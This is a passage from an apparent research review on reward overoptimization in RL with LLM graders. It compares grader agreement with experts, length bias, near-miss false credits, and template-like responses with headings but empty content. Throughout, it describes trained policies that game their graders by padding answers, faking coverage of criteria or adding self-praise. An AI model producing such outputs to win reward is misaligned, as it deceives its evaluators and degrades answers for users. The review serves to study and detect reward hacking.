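With the filter, the grader's agreement rose to 95.9%, but this figure is hard to accept as it stands. In that comparison, the experts had a third option, which was to say that a criterion should not count. The filter alone also can't explain the increase. Without it, the grader was wrong on 27.8% of pairings, and the filter dropped 15.1% of pairings. Even if every dropped pairing had been an error, 12.7% would remain, yet the paper reports pass–fail errors on only 1.8%. Either the grader's verdicts or the experts' labels must have changed between the two comparisons.

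The expert labels may have changed between the two comparisons. The experts passed 38.0% of the unfiltered pairings in the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B but 36.0% of the same pairings in the comparison with Claude Opus 5. This suggests that they labelled the pairings again for each model, and they may have seen that model's verdicts while doing so.

Yin and colleagues also had experts compare the finished policies without knowing which was which. The experts preferred the policy trained with the filter in 72 of 100 HealthBench pairs and 79 of 100 PRBench pairs. These preferences are good evidence for the method, but they don't show how often the grader's verdicts on those responses were right.

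By their thresholds, more than 40% of the criteria in HealthBench training were unstable when GPT-OSS-120B graded the same response repeatedly. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as their strong grader, so some of the criteria counted as "newly credited" may have changed grade by chance between two checkpoints. This would produce a steady exploitation rate even if the policy had learned nothing.

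### How well do panels match experts?

The case against the weak grader depends on the models that overruled it. Mahmoud and colleagues' check of their panel, mentioned earlier, used about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain. Macro-F1 is the average of one score for passes and one for fails, each calculated as:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly included + wrongly left out)

If errors are equally common in both directions, a macro-F1 of 80 means 80% agreement when half of the verdicts are passes and about 83% when 30% are.

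| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

Mahmoud and colleagues note that human raters agree with one another at about this level on similar benchmarks, so the panel may agree with experts nearly as well as experts agree with one another. But the strong grader agrees with experts just as well as the panel does. These scores therefore give little reason to think an expert would side with the panel when it rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B has credited. The exploitation rates of 15% to 28% under the strong grader could consist largely of disagreements between equally good judges.

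The panel members also agree with each other much more than they agree with experts. Each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. If two judges each made independent errors on 20% of verdicts, they would agree on only 68%. The two checks used different responses, so the comparison is loose, but the members clearly share many of their departures from expert opinion. Requiring all three to reject a criterion guards against an error by one model but does little about errors they share.

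### Could the gold judge have changed instead?

Yang and colleagues collected no human verdicts and rely on their argument, described earlier, about constant bias. A short derivation shows how far it goes. Let H be the share of criteria that the responses truly meet. Suppose a judge credits a share a of the unmet criteria and rejects a share b of the met ones. Its average score is then:

score = a + (1 − a − b) × H

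For any judge better than chance, the error rates a and b sum to less than 1, so the score rises when H rises and falls when H falls. If two judges have different but constant error rates, their scores must therefore move in the same direction. If one score rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error rates have changed.

The formula also applies while both scores are rising. The less accurate judge has the larger a + b, so its score rises less when the policy really improves. If the grader is the less accurate judge and its errors are constant, the gap should shrink as the policy improves. If the gap grows instead, that suggests the errors are changing, even before the gold score starts to fall.

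The argument doesn't establish which judge changed. The grader may have started to credit more unmet criteria, or the gold judge may have started to reject more met ones, perhaps because it penalizes a style that the policy has learned. Error rates can also shift if training changes which criteria the responses meet, even when both judges treat each criterion as they did before.

The co-scientist study offers a rare look at whether this happens, because its experts marked individual criteria for both the starting policy and the trained one. Goel and colleagues compared those marks with the verdicts of three frontier models. (They do not give the same comparison for the grader that supplied the rewards, which would have measured the change in its agreement with experts directly.)

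| Judge | Agreement with experts, starting policy | Agreement with experts, trained policy | Share of expert-passed criteria that the judge also passed, starting policy | The same share, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.0% | 44.0% | 31.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 52.6% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 39.7% | 22.1% | 29.3% |

Agreement is low mostly because the models graded more strictly than the experts. The experts usually passed a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, while the models rejected more than half of the criteria that the experts passed. Many of the credits that a strict gold judge marks as false would therefore be correct by the experts' standard.

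The judges' error rates changed. On criteria that the experts had passed, GPT-5 became 7 points more lenient and Gemini became 4 points stricter. With about 1,000 criteria per policy, the standard error of such a change is at least 2 points, so only GPT-5's change is clearly more than chance. Gemini's agreement with the experts fell by 5.9 points, partly because the experts passed more of the trained policy's criteria, and Gemini disagrees with them most often on criteria they pass. This alone would have lowered its agreement by about 2.4 points.

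Shifts of this kind would change a gold score by roughly 2 to 6 points, enough to produce the 3-point fall in Yang and colleagues' medical run without any loss of quality. They are too small to explain the 15-point growth in the medical gap, and far too small to explain the 21.5-point fall in science. This comparison spans different judges and tasks, and the research plans came from only 100 steps of training, so a gold judge's scores might drift further in a longer run. For the science run, though, there is separate evidence that the answers got worse. Late in training, all of the 8B policy's responses without dropout hit the length limit, and Yang and colleagues describe responses from this stage as mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

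## Does high agreement before training predict a small decline?

High agreement before training only roughly predicts a small decline. A grader that starts with much lower agreement usually ends up further from the gold judgment, as the weak rubric grader did in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. But among graders that all start with high agreement, small differences poorly predict which ones will keep it. Liu and colleagues trained policies against several graders with nearly the same starting agreement and got opposite results.

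### How Liu and colleagues measured agreement

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It scored responses to many kinds of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores to serve as graders. Some graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The graders that reasoned first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and then were trained with RL that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

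Each grader then supplied the reward for policies that started from three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, during which the grader and the gold judge both scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues compared each grader with the gold judge on 738 test responses. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) defines as:

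α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. According to the software paper *krippendorffsalpha*, Krippendorff recommends squared differences for numerical scores, so one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones. With two judges, Dₒ is the average squared difference between their scores for the same response. Dₑ is the average squared difference between two scores picked at random from the whole set.

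Liu and colleagues multiply alpha by 100. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, Dₑ is 12.5, so an alpha of 87.8 corresponds to a typical difference of about 1.2 points between the two judges, and an alpha of 85.9 to about 1.3 points. An alpha of 88 doesn't mean that the judges gave the same score 88% of the time.

### Similar agreement, different outcomes

The table lists six of the fine-tuned graders in order of their agreement before training. "RL only" means the grader learned to reason without imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

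| Grader | Agreement before training (α × 100) | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Ended in overoptimization |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Ended in overoptimization |
| 8B, reasoning, RL only | 85.99 | Ended in overoptimization |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, RL only | 85.10 | Ended in overoptimization |

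Among these graders, starting agreement predicted no better than chance whose policies would keep improving. Of the eight pairs that match a grader whose policies kept improving with one whose policies didn't, the grader with the better outcome had the higher starting agreement in four. Policies kept improving for the grader with the second-lowest agreement but not for the one with the highest.

The differences in agreement are also small compared with their likely error. If the differences between the judges' scores are roughly normal, each alpha has a standard error of about 0.6 to 0.8 points with 738 responses. The table is therefore weak evidence that a grader with lower agreement can be the better choice, but much stronger evidence that an alpha near 90 offers no protection.

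The two "kept rising" results do not show that the policies were good, because their outputs also misled the gold judge. A flat gap can therefore hide a decline. Graders that had learned the gold judge's reasoning may also have learned its weaknesses. This doubt does not apply to the four failures, because the gold judge itself gave those policies low scores.

Alpha would not have been much use for tracking these declines, because most policies trained with non-reasoning graders eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their grader. If a grader gives every response a 9, alpha is zero or negative, even if the gold judge also gives nearly every response a 9. Alpha therefore can't distinguish a grader that is badly wrong from one that is nearly right, whereas the gap between average scores can.

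Liu and colleagues also trained graders that choose the better of two responses, and in that test the grader with higher agreement before training did have the better outcome. The reasoning grader picked the same response as the gold judge 94.8% of the time, and the policy trained with it kept improving in the gold judge's comparisons. The non-reasoning grader agreed 90.0% of the time, and its policy overoptimized. This is only one pair of graders, and the policy with the better result had again learned to mislead its judges.

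### Grader size, reasoning effort and the KL penalty

Larger non-reasoning graders generally delayed the decline and let the gold score reach a higher peak, much as larger proxies did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But policies trained with non-reasoning graders of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, had severely overoptimized by the end of training.

Using a reasoning grader did not always prevent a decline either. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning grader peaked higher and then declined less steeply than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

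The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B grader on gold-judge reasoning of different lengths:

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement before training (α × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 |

In this case, higher agreement accompanied better outcomes. Policies trained with the low-effort grader received high rewards sooner and overoptimized more severely than those trained with the medium-effort grader, and policies trained with the high-effort grader had the highest gold scores on average. The low-effort grader was also trained on fewer examples (125,000, compared with about 165,000 for the others), which may partly explain its lower agreement.

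Llama policies trained with the 14B non-reasoning grader overoptimized in a similar way without a KL penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

### Evidence from other graders

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a similar mismatch with graders tested against existing preference labels. On three benchmarks, a 14B grader and a 32B grader were within 0.6 percentage points of each other in accuracy. The researchers used each grader to train the same 8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and general tasks, the policy trained with the 14B grader kept improving, while the one trained with the 32B grader got much worse.

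The two graders differed in the reasons they gave. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each correct choice rested on the right reason. In their example, a grader correctly picks a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but picks it because it contains a bulleted list. On one benchmark, 59% of the 32B grader's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of the 14B grader's. A grader like this can score well on ordinary pairs, where the better response often has the tidier format, but training with it can add lists to responses without making them more sympathetic.

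Across all the graders, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with how well the resulting policies performed. A stricter score, which also required the right reason, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But the low correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the 32B grader. For the other six graders, the published figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide for most of the graders but failed badly for the 32B grader, which could not have been identified as the exception from its accuracy.

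*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that high accuracy on it is necessary but not sufficient for good results from RL, and that accuracy predicts results better for best-of-n sampling than for RL. This makes sense because best-of-n responses stay closer to the kind the benchmark tests.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that starting accuracy matters. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level maths word problems. The graders saw each solution but not the correct answer. A program made the gold judgments by checking the final answers, so a persuasive response could not mislead it.

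Wang measured each grader's accuracy before training as an AUC, the chance that the grader scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. The table covers the seven graders used with the 0.5B policy. Wang set each pass mark so that the grader accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start.

| Grader | AUC before training | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted at steps 101–150 |
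|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |

The most accurate grader declined least, and the two least accurate ended up accepting nearly everything. Across the 12 combinations of policy and grader, the rank correlation between AUC and how far the grader was eventually fooled was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The link between AUC and how soon the grader was fooled was unclear (0.51, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.92).

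Even the best grader's decline was not small, since the share of wrong solutions it accepted roughly tripled. Graders with similar starting figures also ended far apart. The Llama 8B and OLMo 7B graders accepted nearly the same share of wrong solutions before training, but afterwards the Llama 8B grader accepted 76% and the OLMo 7B grader accepted 89%.

Wang also tested the prediction on three new graders. AUC ranked all three correctly, but a random guess would do so one time in six, so the test was inconclusive.

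Two differences likely explain why starting accuracy was more useful here than in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Wang's graders differed much more from one another, and Wang measured their accuracy on the starting policies' own solutions, whereas Liu and colleagues used responses from a mixed pool of language models.

### Why an average misses what training finds

An agreement figure gives every test response the same weight, but training favours the highest-scoring ones, which include some of the grader's worst mistakes.

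Suppose the grader gives one of the 738 test responses a 9 and the gold judge gives it a 0, the largest possible disagreement. With the same standard deviation as before, this lowers alpha by only about 0.9 points on the 100-point scale. If such responses occur once in 10,000, the test set has a 93% chance of containing none. But in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a policy generated at least 1,024 responses per step, or more than 1.2 million over 1,200 steps. It would produce more than 120 such responses even if training never made them more common.

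Errors matter much less when they are scattered, with some responses scored a little too high and others a little too low for no consistent reason. These errors still lower agreement, but the policy has nothing to learn from them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly criticizes ranking accuracy for treating all of a reward model's errors as equally harmful. Measures that weighted errors by how much they harm training usually predicted the policy's performance better, though the correlation could still be weak.

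Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction that researchers can make before training. The risk from a given kind of bad response depends on how often the policy writes it and how often the grader wrongly accepts it:

exposure = share of the policy's responses × share wrongly accepted

Multiplying a kind of response's share of the output by how often it fools the grader, and then by the number of responses per step, gives its expected number of false rewards per step. With 256 responses per step, as in their experiments, a kind that makes up 0.1% of the output and fools the grader 90% of the time receives about 0.2 false rewards per step. A kind that makes up 2% of the output and fools the grader 60% of the time receives about 3. The second should spread first, even though the grader is better at catching it.

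Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems, using seven graders and a 1.5B policy. They first fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 known kinds of bad response at chosen rates. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit at least one kind. The kind it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only 6, and it was the most common at the start in only 2.

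The researchers also used 24 of the runs to check how well each measure separated the kinds of response the policy exploited from those it didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure before training | Score |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| Rate of wrong acceptance | 0.937 |
| Share of the policy's responses | 0.847 |
| Grader's overall accuracy | 0.379 |

The score for overall accuracy is misleadingly poor because each grader has only one accuracy figure, which can't rank different kinds of response given to the same grader. Comparing two graders directly is fairer. Policies exploited a grader with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a grader with 93.3% accuracy in one run out of three. The more accurate grader was worse at rejecting some of the responses that the policy had learned to write.

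An exploitable weakness can have little effect on an agreement rate. In the main runs, every kind of response that took hold had at least 1.92 expected false rewards per step, or 0.75% of the 256 responses. A weakness just above this level lowers agreement on the starting policy's responses by less than one percentage point. Exposure counts false rewards separately for each kind of response, while an agreement rate combines the same false rewards with the grader's harmless errors.

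Prompt difficulty also mattered. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, where the vulnerable graders accepted only about a fifth of responses early in training, compared with almost two thirds on easy problems. A false reward has more effect when few other responses to the same prompt are rewarded, and its effect was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

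Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they planted only two kinds of response, chosen so that exposure predicted one and a simpler measure predicted the other. Exposure was right all six times, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps. In the other four runs, they blocked one kind of response by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the next kind in three of the four.

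These results are strong, but the setting is narrow. On its own, the base policy rarely wrote the bad responses (19 times in about 175,000), and in three comparison runs without planted responses, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The method also requires knowing in advance which kinds of response to look for, and it predicts only which kind will spread first. In several runs, a different kind that the grader accepted more often took over later.

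A test of the starting policy might therefore have given little warning of what happened in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Their policies' gold scores under the reasoning graders rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies developed their strategy during training. Testing a policy before training can't measure how often it will use a strategy it hasn't learned yet.

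## Which features of the responses lead graders to give false credit?

After training, researchers can collect the responses that a grader wrongly credited and look for what they have in common. Reward models often favour longer responses, as Stiennon and colleagues documented in 2020. Rubric graders mostly give false credit to near misses, responses that almost meet a criterion. Experiments that changed the length of responses, or the grader's preference for length, show that length itself can affect a reward model's scores. The evidence on near misses comes from categorising errors after they occurred, so it reveals less about causes.

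### Length

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labelers and the reward models then chose between the original and the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.2% of the time and the 6.7B reward model preferred it 66.0% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, the figures were 88.6% and 89.2%. (These come from the appendix. The main text gives 76.4% and 62.6% for the shorter edits.)

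This bias barely shows in the average over all edits, because about three quarters of them made the summary longer. Overall, the reward model preferred the improved version 83.7% of the time, and people preferred it 85.6% of the time. A policy that learned to cut needless words would still get too little reward.

These edits also changed what the summaries said, so length may not be the only reason for the difference. Another test added length without adding information, by comparing a post's title, used as its summary, with the same title written twice. The 1.3B reward model preferred the single title in 84.6% of cases, but the 6.7B model in only 58.4%. Repetition misled the larger model far more often, even though that model agreed with people more often in general.

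A preference for longer summaries doesn't seem to explain why the 6.7B reward model agreed less with people after training. On pairs from the supervised model, it chose the longer summary 60.3% of the time, 3.4 points more often than labelers did. On pairs from the RL policy, the difference was nearly the same, at 4.0 points. For the 1.3B reward model, the difference grew from 2.6 to 6.2 points, but the standard error of that change is about 3 points.

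In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a policy's gain in reward came from longer responses. They used PPO to train Llama 7B policies on three tasks, sorted the responses into bands 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. A gain within a band must come almost entirely from something other than length.

They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length. For a response of n tokens and a target length of L, it was:

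reward = 1 − |n/L − 1|

The table shows win rates against the starting model. Simulated annotators like those of Dubois and colleagues judged 500 responses per task, so each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

| Task | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward model | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
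| Web questions | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. The simulated annotators may also favour long answers, but this would explain only part of the result. On web questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped, because it discourages repetitive padding and leaves adding detail as the main way to lengthen an answer.

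The preference data favored long answers only slightly, since always choosing the longer answer would have matched between 56% and 63% of the labels. But among responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. This suggests that the models learned the easy pattern first and relied on it too much.

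To test this, the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, and trained new reward models on the rest. For technical questions, the correlation with length disappeared (−0.09), and the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%. But the policy trained with it wrote answers of only 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. The new reward model agreed less with the labels but produced a better policy, probably because some of the original model's agreement had come from length. The same treatment failed on the other two tasks. The new reward model for web questions was barely better than chance, and the one for conversation still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

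Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in DPO, where the policy is in effect its own grader. Response length explained much more of the variation in the policy's implicit reward for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and more when a tight constraint kept the model near its starting point. They hypothesize that models with little capacity rely on simple features. They also tried a version of DPO that corrects for length, but it still overoptimized, perhaps more than standard DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere.

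Some reward models favour short answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school-level maths problems, with concise and verbose versions of the correct answers. The prompt for the verbose versions specified a rewrite at least two to three times as long with the same answer. One 8-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer over an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but 56.2% when it was verbose. Three others also did worse with verbose answers. The fifth, an older and smaller model, chose correctly 49.5% of the time with concise answers and 83.7% with verbose ones.

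The researchers then intervened to remove the length bias. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on verbose answers rose to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. The older model's accuracy on verbose answers fell to 46.6%, so its earlier success had apparently depended on length.

Policies trained with rubrics also write longer responses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one. In science the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. Length rose considerably even in the runs with relatively few false credits, so length alone is a poor warning sign. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), length stayed stable when the reward included a length penalty and grew without limit when the researchers removed it. They report no matching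 gain in correctness.

### Near misses

In the most detailed study of false credits, Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases from their four main runs in which the grader credited a criterion that all three panel members rejected. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the grader and the panel, then wrote one sentence on why the grader had failed. The researchers grouped these sentences into three main types, each with two sub-types, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned every case to a sub-type.

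| Main type | Sub-type | Share of false credits | What the grader accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met (36.0%) | Missing part | 32.9% | One of two things that the criterion requires |
| | Incomplete list | 3.1% | Fewer items than the criterion requires |
| Implied, not stated (34.6%) | Inferred claim | 17.9% | A claim that the response never makes but that seems to follow from it |
| | Missing support | 16.6% | The main claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification |
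| Imprecise match (29.4%) | Substituted concept | 8.3% | A related but different concept |
| | Topic match | 21.1% | Text on the right topic that doesn't make the required claim |

These invented examples show one false credit of each main type:

| Main type | Criterion | Response | Grader's verdict | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met | States that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach and advises taking it with food | "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach." | Met | Not met: no advice about food |
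| Implied, not stated | States that antibiotics don't work against viruses | "You have a cold, so rest and drink fluids. You don't need antibiotics." | Met | Not met: the reader has to infer the reason |
| Imprecise match | States that iron deficiency is the most common cause of anaemia | "Iron is important for healthy blood." | Met | Not met: right topic, but a different claim |

The types can overlap. A criterion that asks for a claim and a reason has two parts, so "missing support" could count as "partly met". If it did, just over half of all false credits would be for responses that gave only part of what the criterion required.

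Clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent these errors. The grading prompt for every model already required a response to meet all parts of a criterion to get credit. The one exception was for lists introduced by phrases such as "for example", where a single item could be enough. Some disagreements over incomplete lists may come from different readings of that exception.

The mix of error types barely changed during training and differed little between medicine and science or between the two graders, though the weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the types reflect basic limits of grading with rubrics, since the two graders failed in such similar ways.

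But the stable mix could also come from the rubrics. Nearly all the criteria require something to appear in the response, and a response can fall just short of such a criterion in only a limited number of ways. If a third of the criteria have two parts, any lenient grader will make many "missing part" errors. The published percentages are shares of the false credits, so they don't show which kind of criterion is most likely to mislead a grader. For instance, if criteria with several parts made up half of all criteria but accounted for only 36% of the false credits, the grader would be more reliable on them than on the rest.

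The way the researchers sorted the cases is another reason for caution. They told GPT-5.4 that the grader had failed and asked it why, so it could not label the grader's verdict correct. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three panel members whose verdicts defined the errors. Its descriptions relied partly on the grader's explanation, which may not be the real reason for the verdict.

Experts as lenient as those in Goel and colleagues' study might accept some of these near misses, especially the "topic match" cases. The taxonomy is therefore most useful for the weak grader, because the strong grader agreed with experts about as well as the panel did.

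### Generic criteria and template-like responses

Yang and colleagues suggest that generic criteria encourage policies to write to a template. Many criteria in their training rubrics, such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized", recur across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn credit for organisation on every prompt, whatever the summary says. Training then reinforces the habit on all those prompts.

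Some prompt-specific criteria also rewarded form. The rubric for a simple question about the chance of rolling certain numbers on a die required "at least four clearly numbered sections with descriptive headings". A medical rubric about a common elbow injury in children required a section with a particular title, a numbered list and an exact phrase. A response can satisfy these criteria without being useful, and the grader would be correct to credit it.

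The late responses from the 8B policy trained without dropout fit this account. They consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and they were more predictable than responses from the policies trained with dropout. Yang and colleagues measured each policy's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about the next token. In science, between steps 300 and 600, entropy was 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with dropout, and 0.356 when dropout removed similar criteria together. The order was the same in medicine, with smaller differences.

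However, generic criteria may not have attracted the most false credits. The researchers compared the step-600 responses with and without dropout for each kind of criterion. Dropout left the grader's overall pass rate nearly unchanged, so false credits probably fell for the kinds of criterion that the gold judge passed more often with dropout. The table gives the gold judge's pass rates for the 8B policies, with dropout removing about half the criteria.

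| Kind of criterion | Without dropout | With dropout | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science: comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% | +14.0 |
| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% | +12.4 |
| Science: impact | 48.9% | 58.0% | +9.1 |
| Science: examples | 59.5% | 63.4% | +3.9 |
| Medicine: awareness of context | 31.3% | 44.0% | +12.7 |
| Medicine: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% | +0.5 |

The largest improvements were on criteria that require thought about the particular question. This is plausibly because the policy learned its template from generic criteria, and the grader then gave false credit for content that the template only seemed to provide. A "Limitations" heading above an empty list, for example, may earn credit for discussing limitations. This would be a "topic match" in Mahmoud and colleagues' terms, although Yang and colleagues did not classify their cases this way. They also don't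 report the grader's pass rate for each kind of criterion, so the table can't show directly where the grader gave false credit.

The pattern was much weaker for the 4B policies. In medicine, the same amount of dropout improved awareness of context by only 0.5 points and communication by 3.2. In science, the better dropout setting improved examples by 6.1 points and comparisons by about as much, but limitations got worse by 3.6.

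Comparing responses from different stages of training can reveal habits like these. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that made such comparisons in training logs to look for reward hacking. It found hacking in all six runs where a policy had learned to exploit a planted bonus, and its best version misjudged the timing by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Giving them the reward scores did not help.

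### Do these features cause the false credits?

The evidence for a causal effect is strongest for length, where researchers directly altered either length or a reward model's response to it. Writing a title twice changed many of a reward model's choices, even though the repetition added no information. Removing length bias from a reward model also changed its choices.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted bonuses show that a grader's preference for a feature can cause that feature to spread. How fast a feature spread seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce it. When the researchers asked the starting policy for each feature, it produced particular words, blessing phrases and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the fixed format only 66% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the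 bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

The bonuses also did different amounts of damage. Compared with training on the same medical rubrics without a bonus, the bonus for particular words lowered the HealthBench score by 3.0 points and the bonus for blessing phrases lowered it by 4.2, both much less than the bonus for self-praise did. On a test of instruction following, the self-praise bonus lowered the score by 9.6 points, and the bonuses for words and format each lowered it by 6.0. A blessing phrase takes up little of an answer, so it may leave most of the useful content intact. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

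Yang and colleagues changed the reward by dropping some of the criteria at each step. In the medical 8B runs, false credits made up 40.4% of verdicts late in training without dropout. This share fell steadily to 37.2% as the dropout rate rose to 50%, and was 37.8% at 60%. All five dropout rates gave fewer false credits than no dropout, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance than if they had compared only two runs.

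Dropping similar criteria together reduced false credits further in all six combinations of domain and model size, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping them together removes the requirement 50% of the time, so a shortcut that satisfies it earns a reward less often. When the researchers gave more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differed most, false credits rose to 42.2%.

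These results suggest that a policy exploits a rubric less when it can't rely on any particular criterion. They don't isolate the template as the cause, because dropout changes the whole reward. Yang and colleagues describe their explanation of how dropout works as a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

There is less evidence on what causes the near misses. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted existing errors but did not test whether changing the responses or criteria would change the verdicts. They did test grading each criterion separately instead of the whole rubric at once. This changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points, so rubric length is probably not the main problem, though the test didn't use the trained policies' answers.

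Splitting up criteria with several parts may also reduce false credit. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that models asked a compound question often focus on its most noticeable part. It replaced a general question about whether a coding agent had succeeded with three narrower ones, about the task's requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Each question alone was 75.2% to 76.4% accurate, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. But these figures don't compare the three questions with the original compound question, and no model was trained against the grader. A direct test would train one policy with compound criteria and another with the same criteria split into parts, then have experts grade both policies' responses.

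## Can responses meet more criteria and still be worse?

Crediting a response for a criterion it doesn't meet is a grading error that a more accurate grader would avoid. But even a grader that judges every criterion correctly can score the worse of two responses higher if the rubric omits something important or gives it too little weight.

Some research on rubric scoring defines the better response as the one that meets more criteria. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, use this definition and look for scoring rules that reproduce the resulting ranking. Testing whether a response can meet more criteria and still be worse requires a judgment from outside the rubric.

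### The same judges, with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues made this comparison for the medical policy they had trained with their strong grader. Their reference panel of three models compared its answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

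The two sets of verdicts were almost unrelated. They agreed on 27.8% of the 432 prompts where neither majority vote was a tie, while unrelated verdicts with the same overall preferences would agree on about 26.6%.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
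| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Overall quality still fell with a better grader, but by less. In the medical runs, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

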